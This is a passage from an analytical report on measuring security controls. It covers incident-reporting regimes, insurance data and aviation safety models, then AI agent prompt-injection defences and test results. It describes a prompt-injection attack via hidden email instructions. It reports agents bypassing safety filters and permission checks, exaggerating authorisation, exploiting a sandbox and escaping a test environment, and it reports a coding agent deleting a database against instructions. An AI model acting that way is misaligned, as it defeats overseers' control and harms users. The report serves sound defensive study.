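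A White House memo of 7 December 2026 might produce some incident data. According to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, the memo gives agencies 12 months to encourage companies to report incidents they have no legal duty to disclose, and to propose ways of reducing the liability that reporting can bring. An agency can promise not to use a report in its own enforcement cases, but it generally can't stop customers from suing, and a customer lawsuit exposed Capital One's breach report. Voluntary reports would also come disproportionately from firms with little to hide.

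### Two plans for a national record

In 2014 the US Department of Homeland Security began working with insurers and corporate security chiefs to plan an anonymous repository of incidents. A 2015 paper from its working group listed 16 categories of data for each incident, including its causes, costs and timeline, the security standards the victim followed and any controls that had deteriorated. This is far more than a breach notice contains. The repository would have met three of the five criteria, but the department never opened it.

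Duplicate reports would have been a problem for the plan, as well as the denominator. The repository might receive three reports of a large firm's breach, from the firm, its insurer and its investigator, but only one report of a small firm's breach. If nobody knew which reports concerned the same firm, large firms would be overrepresented, and analysts couldn't link incidents to earlier network scans. A trusted third party could solve both of these problems by replacing each firm's name with a code and keeping the list that matches codes to names.

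The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to review cyber policy, proposed a Bureau of Cyber Statistics in March 2020. A 2021 Senate bill would have required insurers and incident-response companies to send data to the bureau, but Congress did not pass the bill.

Insurers' records include firms that had no incident, so the bureau could have calculated incident rates from the start. It could also have required insurers to word their questions about controls the same way. The proposal left most of these details to the future bureau, so whether it would have done so is unknown.

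### What insurance regulators collect

State insurance regulators already collect a small part of what the bureau would have needed. US insurers reported 56,323 cyber claims and 5.84 million policies in force for 2025, according to *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). That is just under one claim per 100 policies.

The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), lists the data insurers must file: claims, premiums, losses, expenses and numbers of policies. Insurers don't have to file information on policyholders' security controls, so the filings can show whether claims are rising, but not whether firms with multi-factor authentication (MFA) make fewer claims.

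Even the overall claim rate is hard to interpret because most policies are endorsements, which add a little cyber cover to another kind of business policy. NAIC's figures for 2024 work out to about 17 claims per 1,000 primary policies, but fewer than one per 1,000 endorsements. In 2025 claims rose by 20% and policies by 33%, so claims per policy fell by about a tenth. But endorsements rose by 54%, so the fall is probably due to a larger share of endorsements rather than safer firms.

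Counts of insurance claims also differ from counts of losses. About three-quarters of the claims that insurers closed in 2024 ended without a payment. For excess policies, which pay only after another policy reaches its limit, the share was 95%. Firms probably notify all their insurers after a serious incident, so one incident may produce several claims.

Regulators could add questions about security controls to the form. They reorganised it once, for the 2024 filings, and NAIC's *2027 Proposed Charges* include recommending further changes. They could ask each insurer how many policyholders of a given size and industry had EDR when their policy began, how many did not, and how many in each group made a claim. Insurers would report only counts, so they would not have to name any firm.

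Pooled insurance data would cover enough policies to compare claim rates precisely. If half of the roughly 1.8 million primary policies in 2024 had covered firms with a given control, chance would have shifted the ratio of claim rates between firms with and without it by only about 2%. Confounding would remain, but analysts could reduce it by comparing firms of the same size and industry. The main obstacle is that insurers regard their questionnaires and claims data as commercial secrets. Publishing only industry totals would reduce what rivals could learn.

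### CIRCIA: 72 hours to report

The most ambitious US attempt is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. Once its reporting requirements take effect, organisations in sectors such as energy, health and finance will have to report a serious incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

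The reporting duty depends on a final rule that is more than a year late. CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it also missed a target of May 2026. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the text isn't public and that outsiders don't know how far CISA has changed its proposal.

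Meanwhile, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. On 9 November the agency expanded the form that other organisations can use voluntarily. The additions record whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and describe the attacker's actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, but they don't cover defences. CISA didn't announce whether it would use the form for CIRCIA.

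#### Whether reports record controls

CIRCIA is unusual in making the assessment of security controls an official purpose. The statute, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Cyber Incident Review*, requires CISA to analyse incident reports "to assess the effectiveness of security controls". Reports must describe the flaws that attackers exploited and "the security defenses that were in place", according to the text on the US government's govinfo site. Under the proposed rule, they would also have to describe the measures in place before the incident, according to Cooley's *CISA opens notice and comment process on CIRCIA draft regulations*.

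For the reports to be useful as evidence about controls, CISA would need to ask every organisation, in the same words, how much of the organisation each control covered. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) proposed a single web form that adapts to the answers, which would suit such questions.

The statute also requires these details only "to the extent applicable and available". Few victims will know within 72 hours how the attacker got in. They must send updates when they learn something substantial, until they have resolved the incident. But a firm whose lawyers ask investigators for oral findings may have much less information "available" than one with a written report.

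#### Who may study the reports

CISA must publish anonymised findings every quarter and look for ways to let academic and private researchers use the data, "to the greatest extent practicable", but researchers have no right of access. The law also exempts reports from freedom-of-information requests. This makes firms more willing to be candid, but it means that outsiders whom CISA turns down can't use such requests to get the reports. Without access to individual records, researchers couldn't adjust for firm size or check CISA's conclusions.

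#### The missing comparison group

The proposed CIRCIA rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to an estimate that Poireault cites. Dividing the number of reports by 316,000 would give a rough incident rate, but not separate rates for organisations with and without a control, because organisations that have no incident would not report which controls they use. As it stands, CIRCIA would therefore produce a larger and more consistent version of a breach report.

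A survey could fill the gap cheaply. Suppose CISA receives 10,000 reports in which 40% of the victims lacked a certain control, and a survey of 2,000 randomly chosen covered organisations finds that 25% lack it. The odds of lacking the control are then twice as high among victims (0.40 ÷ 0.60) as among covered organisations in general (0.25 ÷ 0.75). The 95% interval for this ratio is about 1.8 to 2.2. The sample is less than 1% of the organisations covered and smaller than the one in Israel's compulsory survey of firms.

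The survey would also have to record size and industry, or the ratio would be confounded by them, as Marsh McLennan's is. It would probably have to be voluntary, because CIRCIA requires reports only from organisations that have had an incident or paid a ransom. Congress could change that, but even a voluntary survey would improve on anything available now if it had a good response rate.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

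Investigators can learn things from a large incident that a reporting form doesn't capture. In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, to investigate such incidents. The board published three reviews. The last covered a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China read email at 22 organisations, including US government departments, by using a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should have retired.

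The review examined controls in detail. It compared Microsoft's handling of keys with that of other cloud companies, some of which replaced theirs automatically. It also described how the State Department used detailed logs to discover the intrusion. Many Microsoft customers didn't have these logs because they came only with a more expensive licence. This is good evidence that logs can reveal such an intrusion, but one case can't show how often they do.

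The board had no power to compel evidence, and some of its members worked for companies that compete with or sell to the firms under review. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against US phone companies. CIRCIA separately requires CISA to review significant incidents and publicise ways to prevent similar ones. But CISA also advises organisations on their defences, so it would sometimes be judging its own advice.

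### What aviation does differently

The board's supporters often compared it to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the US. But crash investigation is only one of the ways people in aviation learn from failure, and the others contribute more to calculating incident rates.

One way to pool incident data is confidential reporting, which US aviation has used since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before adding reports to a public database. If the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), finds out about a violation from another source, it will normally waive the penalty for anyone who reported it to NASA within ten days. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

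Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System reveal hazards but not how common they are, because people choose whether to send them. NASA warns against using them to estimate frequency. A similar system for cybersecurity would help defenders learn about near misses, but like breach reports, it would lack the denominator needed to calculate incident rates.

Many airlines send speed, height and other measurements recorded on routine flights to a programme that the non-profit MITRE runs with the FAA. An airline can compare its own rate of badly controlled landing approaches with the pooled rate, but can't see any named competitor's rate. The FAA generally doesn't use the data to punish crews. Because the data also covers flights without problems, analysts can calculate how often a problem occurs and check whether a new procedure reduces it.

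When a plane crashes, the NTSB investigates independently of the FAA and can demand evidence. The airline and manufacturer supply technical staff, but their lawyers can't be members of the investigation. US law bars people suing for damages from using the board's report as evidence, though they can use the underlying facts. After a US data breach, by contrast, the breached organization's own lawyer often directs the investigation.

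### Why flight safety is easier to measure

Airlines know how many flights they operate, and a crash is almost impossible to hide, whereas an intruder may remain on a firm's network for months without anyone noticing. Aircraft of the same model are also much more alike than two firms' networks, so a lesson from one aircraft usually applies to the others.

Even so, crashes are too rare to show whether most safety measures work. Suppose a country's airlines have one fatal accident every five years. The trial of a control that halves a 1% risk needed about 47 incidents in the group without it, and collecting that many accidents would take 235 years. Airlines therefore track precursors, such as badly controlled landing approaches, which are common enough to count every month.

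In aviation, precursors such as bad approaches are fairly dependable proxies for crashes, because investigators have traced crashes to them and the physics of landing doesn't change when pilots improve. Precursors are less dependable in security because attackers adapt. Firms could close the network ports that gangs use most and still have as many incidents as before. Aviation has the same problem with hijackers, which makes it hard to calculate how many hijackings airport screening prevents.

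Several parts of the aviation system could still carry over. Legal protection for investigators' findings would remove a major reason not to write them down. A reporting body with no power to punish could collect reports of near misses. Pooled flight data is the most valuable model because cloud and security companies already hold similar records, covering settings and logins for all their customers, including those that have no incident. A neutral body could combine these records with insurance claims, replace names with codes and show each company only its own results alongside the average. It would need to repeat the analysis regularly because attackers would adapt to firms' responses.

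### The Atlantic Council's proposal to measure harm

Scott's 2025 report for the Atlantic Council addresses national policy rather than individual controls. It argues that the government should judge its cyber policy by the harm incidents cause, and that incident reporting should be broad and consistent enough to measure that harm across the economy. Such reporting would help settle whether the problem is getting worse.

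A national total would still not reliably show which policies work, because a few disasters can dominate it. Suppose a country has 1,000 ordinary incidents a year that cost $100,000 each, and a new policy halves them, saving $50 million. If one $1 billion attack happens the same year, total harm rises from $100 million to $1.05 billion, and the policy looks like a failure. The government would need to publish the number of incidents in each size range alongside the total. To learn about particular controls, it would also need to record which ones the victims and similar organisations had.

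The usual objection to pooling incident data is cost. CISA estimated that CIRCIA would cost over $2.6 billion by 2033 and bring in more than 200,000 reports, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024). That is about $13,000 per report, although the total includes the cost of learning the rules and storing records.

Whether the rule is good value depends on how much harm a typical incident causes. The rule would pay for itself by preventing about 520 incidents if each cost $4.99 million, the average that IBM reports for a breach. It would have to prevent about 22,000 if each cost $116,000, which Hinton reports as the average claim at Coalition. The two figures measure different things at different kinds of firm, and neither is a reliable average for the incidents that CIRCIA covers. Scott's argument for measuring harm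 therefore applies to the reporting rule too.

Businesses also object to duplicate reporting. A single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, as Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes. The proposed CIRCIA rule would cover about 72,000 defence contractors, which already report to the Pentagon. The national cyber director says "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

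CIRCIA allows an organisation to skip the CISA report if it must send "substantially similar" information to another agency that has agreed to share it. This is sensible, but if the other agency's form doesn't ask about defences and CISA accepts it anyway, the control data for a whole industry could be missing. A common set of questions would reduce both the reporting burden and this gap. A working group of state insurance regulators has unanimously adopted a project for a central portal for cyber event notices (NAIC, 2026).

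The most serious objection is that pooling data could expose victims. Removing names may not hide a hospital if it was the only one in its state to close because of ransomware that month. Attackers would also want the database, since it would show which defences each infrastructure operator lacked. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held security assessments of chemical plants, although the agency found no evidence that they had taken any.

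Regulators can't use a CIRCIA report as evidence in an enforcement action, but a security executive quoted by Poireault points out that this protection doesn't cover the underlying incident or answers that CISA obtains by subpoena. CISA could reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the records in a secure facility and letting approved researchers analyse them there. It could then check their results before release and combine any groups small enough to identify a victim.

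## What is known about whether AI agent defences work

Developers of AI agents now publish detailed figures on how often test attacks fool their models, but far less about how often real attacks succeed. Surveys of firms about agent incidents have many of the same weaknesses as older security surveys. Models have clearly become harder to fool in tests, but nobody outside the developers can tell how much any defence reduces the number of incidents.

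### The defences in use

In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The card gives a simple example of prompt injection. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden instructions and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. This is possible because a language model takes in the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will follow only the request.

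One defence is to train the model to resist planted instructions. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to write realistic examples, then trained its Gemini model to ignore them and carry on with the user's task. OpenAI trains its models against a similar attacker, GPT-Red. Customers get this protection without doing anything, but training only makes the model less likely to follow planted instructions.

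Filters are separate programs that check what the agent reads or what it is about to do. Anthropic runs one set of checks on incoming content, and in its coding tool a second filter blocks actions that look dangerous. The hidden text in the email might trigger the first, and the attempt to forward a month of mail might trigger the second. Anthropic points out that an attack has to defeat both. If each filter missed 5% of attacks and their misses were unrelated, 0.25% would get past both. But an instruction disguised well enough to pass the first filter may also include a plausible reason for sending the mail, which could fool the second. If the same attacks fooled both filters, 5% would get through.

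Limited permissions work even when the attacker fools the model completely. An agent that can read mail but not send it can't forward anything. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI compares its agents to customer service staff, who can issue refunds only up to a fixed cap. However, restricting an agent also makes it less useful.

Human approval requires the agent to ask before it takes a risky step. When OpenAI's software detects that an agent is about to send conversation data to a third party, it shows the user the data and blocks the transfer unless the user agrees. Google also asks users to confirm some actions. Approval depends on the user's attention, though, and someone who has approved fifty harmless requests in a day may not read the next one.

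Isolation confines the agent to a sandbox, an environment with its own files and restricted connections, so that a hijacked agent can do little damage elsewhere. Sandboxes can have flaws too, and one of Anthropic's outside testers saw Mythos 5.1 exploit one to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the event as low severity.

Logging and monitoring record what an agent does so that people can notice a problem and cut off the agent's access. OpenAI monitors all tool use by its GPT-6 Astra model, and its internal system alerts staff who can stop the work. A log also preserves the order of events, information that studies of security controls often lack. But a log prevents little if nobody is ready to act on it. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports that ISACA, a professional association, surveyed more than 1,800 security staff and found that 64% of their organisations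 had never rehearsed an AI incident.

### Results from tests

Tests have a large advantage over data from firms because a developer can run the same attacks on the same agent with a filter on and then off, which removes confounding. They can therefore show quite precisely how a defence affects those attacks. Under the five-item test, they record the state of the controls very well but do not record real-world outcomes.

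The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent follows the planted instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks planted in outside content, up from 96.23%, which means the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, by a factor of 18. However, OpenAI used the same attacker, GPT-Red, to train the model and to run this test, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with that attacker's style. In its tests of jailbreaks, where users try to get a model to give forbidden help, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training.

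Outside testers reduce this problem. The security company Gray Swan organises public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. It worked with developers and British and American government institutes to turn these attacks into a benchmark of 37 scenarios, in which attackers try to steal or destroy data, take over systems or trigger payments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September Anthropic said its Fable 5.1 model was its most robust yet on this benchmark.

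The table lists figures for other 2026 models alongside these results. The GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the Fable 5 figures from the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), and the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat.

| Model and date | What the attackers targeted | Number of attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
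| GPT-6 Astra, September | Agent reading outside content | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6, August | Agent reading outside content | Not comparable with the rows below | 2.94% to 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding agent | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding agent, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
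| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Agent controlling a screen, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Agent controlling a screen, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Agent controlling a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

The rows for Opus 4.6 are the most informative because they vary one thing at a time. No attack succeeded when the model wrote code, but most attackers succeeded when the same model controlled a screen, so a single figure for a model can mislead a buyer who plans to use it differently. Adding safeguards cut the success rate after 200 attempts by just over a quarter, but attackers who made that many attempts still succeeded more often than not.

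If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would reach a 78.6% success rate after about eight attempts. It took them 200, so some situations must be much easier to exploit than others. A firm whose agent works in one of the easy situations faces a much higher risk than the average.

A measured attack success rate of zero is also uncertain. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20.

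Comparisons over time are weaker than comparisons within one test. In February, attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in coding had a success rate of 0%, but Digital Applied reports 2.09% for the newer Opus 4.8. Either the newer model was easier to fool or the test had become harder. A harder test would be useful, since Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. Google's own test attacks have to extract private information from many different conversations that the attacker can't see in advance. OpenAI has dropped two of its older tests because recent models pass them almost every time.

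Comparable 2026 figures for Google's Gemini models are hard to find. In the 2025 figures, SecurityWeek reports, attacks in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. In August of that year Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". Schneier's standard was complete security, which no test can establish, so the 2026 results don't refute him, but they do show that attackers now need more attempts or better attacks. SecurityBrief UK noted in its coverage of Google's research that defences that stop basic attacks often do much worse against attackers who adapt to them.

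Resistance to planted instructions doesn't help when the harmful request comes from the user. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 61 malicious coding requests, ten times each, and the model refused 90.3% of the time. It refused 85.7% of 112 harmful tasks that involved controlling a computer, compared with 93.75% for Opus 5. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra safeguards in its products, so the results reflect only the model's training.

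Developers also replace their models quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, two months after Fable 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews another system card with its own section on prompt injection. An insurer would rarely get a year of claims for one version of an agent.

### Evidence from real use

A few incidents from 2025 are well documented. In July a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database with no attacker involved, although the customer had told it to make no changes. In August thieves stole the access tokens of Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, and used them to copy customer data from hundreds of firms. The tokens gave them the agent's access directly, so they didn't have to fool it. Training a model to ignore planted instructions would not have helped in either case, but tighter permissions could have limited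 the damage.

So far, there are more public demonstrations of prompt injection than confirmed losses from it. In June 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could have let an attacker extract a firm's data by sending one email. Researchers had found the flaw, and Microsoft knew of no customers who had been harmed by it. The lack of confirmed losses may mean that criminals rarely use prompt injection, or that victims don't notice it or don't tell anyone. *AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026) reports that MITRE added prompt injection to ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack techniques, in October 2026, but a catalogue entry doesn't show how often a technique is used.

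Developers have released a little data from their own use of agents. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found it working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by exaggerating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched further agents with permission checks switched off. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, always in an attempt to finish the user's task.

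This is better than most evidence in the field because it has a denominator. But it measures how often an agent exceeds its permissions, not how often outsiders hijack it, and it covers only what the monitors detected. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a company whose staff generate a million responses a day would have 100 such events daily. Anthropic doesn't suggest that these events caused serious harm.

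In a simulation close to real use, OpenAI tested models on more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, and Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. Using the same kind of work for both models is a good design. But OpenAI also found Astra better at evading monitors, at least when testers told it to, so fewer warnings could mean less misbehaviour, less detection or some of each. Astra stayed within its limits more reliably in OpenAI's other tests, which makes the first explanation more likely.

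OpenAI has also published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from a six-month period. Willison, in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, highlights one about models in training. When an agent runs short of space for text, it summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. Some models wrote instructions into these summaries that undermined their own later behaviour. Like crash investigations, such reports can reveal a failure that nobody had thought to test for, but they can't show how often such failures happen.

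The Astra system card also mentions stricter controls on training and evaluation, which OpenAI introduced after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The decision was sensible, but when incidents prompt stricter controls, reverse causality can make the controls look ineffective in a survey.

There seem to be no public claims data on agents. Insurers may well have paid for losses involving an agent, but a claim for a fraudulent payment needn't record whether a person or an agent approved it. Policy wording could make these losses even harder to identify. Lawyers quoted by Hinton explain that cover for social engineering commonly applies to "an employee's good-faith reliance" on a fraudulent message, and it is unclear how insurers would treat an agent that relied on one.

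### What the surveys measure

In September 2026, IRONSCALES, which sells AI-powered email security, commissioned a survey of 501 US IT and security leaders at companies with 1,000 to 10,000 employees. Hinton reports that 77% said an AI agent had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in the past 12 months, including 57% who reported a confirmed case.

The definition of an incident is very broad. The chief executive of IRONSCALES confirmed to Hinton that it includes an AI tool summarising a phishing email, even if nobody acts on the summary. The most common type of incident, at 42% of the 384 companies that had one, was an AI tool summarising or acting on a malicious email. The next most common, at 41%, was an attacker using an AI tool in a phishing attempt, which doesn't require the victim to have an agent.

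Fewer respondents reported more serious events. About a quarter of all 501 said an AI tool had exposed sensitive information, and a similar share said one had wrongly triggered a payment, a system change or another process. Both figures include suspected cases. IRONSCALES has no data on financial losses or account takeovers and did not ask about insurance.

RSA, which sells software for controlling logins and access, sponsored a larger survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders in nine countries. Hinton (2026) reports in *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* that 40.7% of them said an agent had led to a security incident at their organisation. RSA did not define "AI agent" or "security incident", and it asked about incidents at any time in the past.

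If both surveys measured the same thing in similar firms, the RSA figure should be the higher one, because it covers incidents at any time and the other covers only the past year. Instead, it is little more than half the other figure. The samples differ in country and company size, but the wording of the questions probably matters more. Either figure could be badly wrong as an estimate of how common agent incidents are.

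RSA found that 49% of leaders who were extremely confident that they could find every agent in their organisation reported an incident, compared with 17% of the least confident. RSA suggests that companies that had an incident may have invested in controls and now feel surer of themselves, or that their confidence may exceed their actual control. The first explanation involves the same timing problem that affected the Israeli survey of firms.

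Better detection would also produce this pattern. If half the firms in each group had an incident, and the most confident noticed 98% of theirs while the least confident noticed 34%, the survey results would be exactly 49% and 17%. As with EDR, a firm that keeps a full list of its agents and their actions is likely to notice more incidents.

The number of agents could also explain the gap. Organisations with more than 10,000 agents had an incident rate of 65%, against 19% for those with fewer than 100. If 65% of the most confident organisations were in the larger group, and the other 35% and all of the least confident were in the smaller group, the most confident would have a rate of 49% and the least confident 19%, even if confidence made no difference. A split that extreme is unlikely, but a smaller difference in agent numbers could still explain part of the gap.

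The survey's result for a specific control goes in the opposite direction. Organisations that could cut off a compromised agent within an hour had an incident rate of 22%, compared with 70% for those that needed more than a week. This is weak evidence that fast revocation prevents incidents, because revocation happens after something has gone wrong and so should reduce the damage more than the number of incidents. The number of agents may also explain some of the gap, because an organisation with a few dozen can probably cut one off quickly and has fewer that can fail. RSA calls these comparisons descriptive and doesn't claim causation.

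RSA did adjust one of its results. Among organisations with an incident involving logins or identities, 26% of those that also had an agent incident reported losses above $10 million, compared with 8% of the others. Adjusting for company size left the gap unchanged, but adjusting for the number of agents narrowed it to about 21% against 9%. The losses covered every type of incident, so agents may not have contributed to them. RSA's chief executive told Hinton that firms with agent incidents seem to report more incidents of every kind. He advises insurers to ask for evidence such as activity logs and tested revocation times instead of a firm's self-assessment. This is good advice, although his company sells products in this area.

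### From a test rate to an incident rate

A test measures what happens once an attack reaches an agent. The number of harmful incidents depends on three other things as well:

harmful incidents per year = number of agents × attacks that reach each agent per year × share of attacks that succeed × share of successes that cause harm

System cards give only the third factor. The hypothetical firms below show how much the other factors matter. Firms A and B use a model with the 0.21% success rate that OpenAI reports for Astra, and firm C uses one with the earlier rate of 3.77%.

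| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacks per agent per year | 5 | 500 | 500 |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 0.21% | 0.21% | 3.77% |
| Share of successes that cause harm | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Harmful incidents per year | 0.01 | 105 | 19 |

Firms A and B have the same model and the same test result, but B has 10,000 times as many incidents. Firm C's model is 18 times as easy to fool as B's, so a test of the model alone would rank C's defences below B's. Yet C has far fewer harmful incidents than B because its agents can do little damage.

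Companies differ considerably in what they let their AI agents access. In the IRONSCALES survey, 30% of the companies that used agents had ones that could reach finance, billing, purchasing or payment systems, and 19% limited their agents to the public web. No public source shows how often attackers target either group.

The success rate of attacks may also differ outside the test. Developers try to make their test attacks strong, and many criminals will send cruder ones, so the real rate could be lower. But criminals can also look for badly configured agents and concentrate on whichever method currently works, which could raise the rate. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult safety tests don't represent ordinary traffic.

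Average success rates also hide a difference between agents and people. In the San Diego phishing trial, each message fooled some employees and not others. But many firms run copies of the same model, so an instruction that works on one copy may work on most of them. A success rate of 0.21% could mean that every attack works on about two agents in every 1,000, or that one attack in 476 works on all of them and the rest never work. In the second case, firms might see no incidents for months and then a thousand on the same day. A study that ended before that day would record no incidents, and the defence would look perfect.

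A filter that did well in a test can also do worse in live use, because attacks make up a much smaller share of what it checks. Suppose a filter catches every attack and wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000. If one item in 100,000 is an attack, the filter will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Staff who handle those alarms may loosen the filter or switch it off, and the attack success rate in the system card will then describe a defence the firm no longer uses.

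## Data-sharing arrangements that could measure AI agent defences

Agent defences should be easier to measure than most security controls because the companies that host AI agents already log what happens in each session, meaning one run of an agent on one task. They can count sessions without an incident as easily as sessions with one, which gives them the denominator that breach reports lack. But no arrangement in force in December 2026 combines session counts with records of which defences were on and what harm followed. The table applies the five-item test to the main arrangements.

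| Arrangement | Outcomes | State of defences | Denominator | Order of events | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Partly, for the incident | No | Yes, for the incident | No right to the reports |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Extreme incidents | No | No | Date only | Yearly summary in California |
| AI Incident Database and OECD monitor | Yes, mostly from the news | Rarely | No | Sometimes | Public |
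| Threat-sharing among AI companies | Rarely | No | No | No | Members only |
| Cyber insurance records | Yes, claims | Rarely, for agents | Yes, policies | Usually | No |
| AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents | No | Yes | No | Date of the audit | Certificates |
| Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Reports, with redactions |

### Incident-reporting laws

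The EU AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. One applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, including the models behind many agents. These providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

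Companies and regulators don't yet agree on which incidents companies must report. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI told the AI Office, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) warns that the Act may not cover future incidents. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* describes two other cases that OpenAI did not report. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, independent researchers said that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm they had tried to exploit the flaw.

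The Act's definition of a serious incident allows such disagreements. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined. If an agent pays a false invoice for €80,000, one company might report serious harm to property and another might not. A company that reports 20 borderline cases would then look more dangerous than one that reports only its worst cases.

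The second duty covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone dies and two days if it disrupts critical infrastructure. Sources disagree about whether this duty is in force. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, while Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the duties that lawmakers planned to delay.

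The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives some support to both. It postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but not the article on incident reporting. A duty that applies only to high-risk systems will probably produce few reports before those rules take effect. Some countries may also have nobody ready to receive them. Forkast reports that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities by June 2026. An ordinary assistant that reads a firm's email is not a high-risk system, so most prompt injection would fall outside this duty.

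California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The state's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The law doesn't require developers to report which defences were on or how many sessions there were. Reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the state must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. Members of the public can also report incidents through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal.

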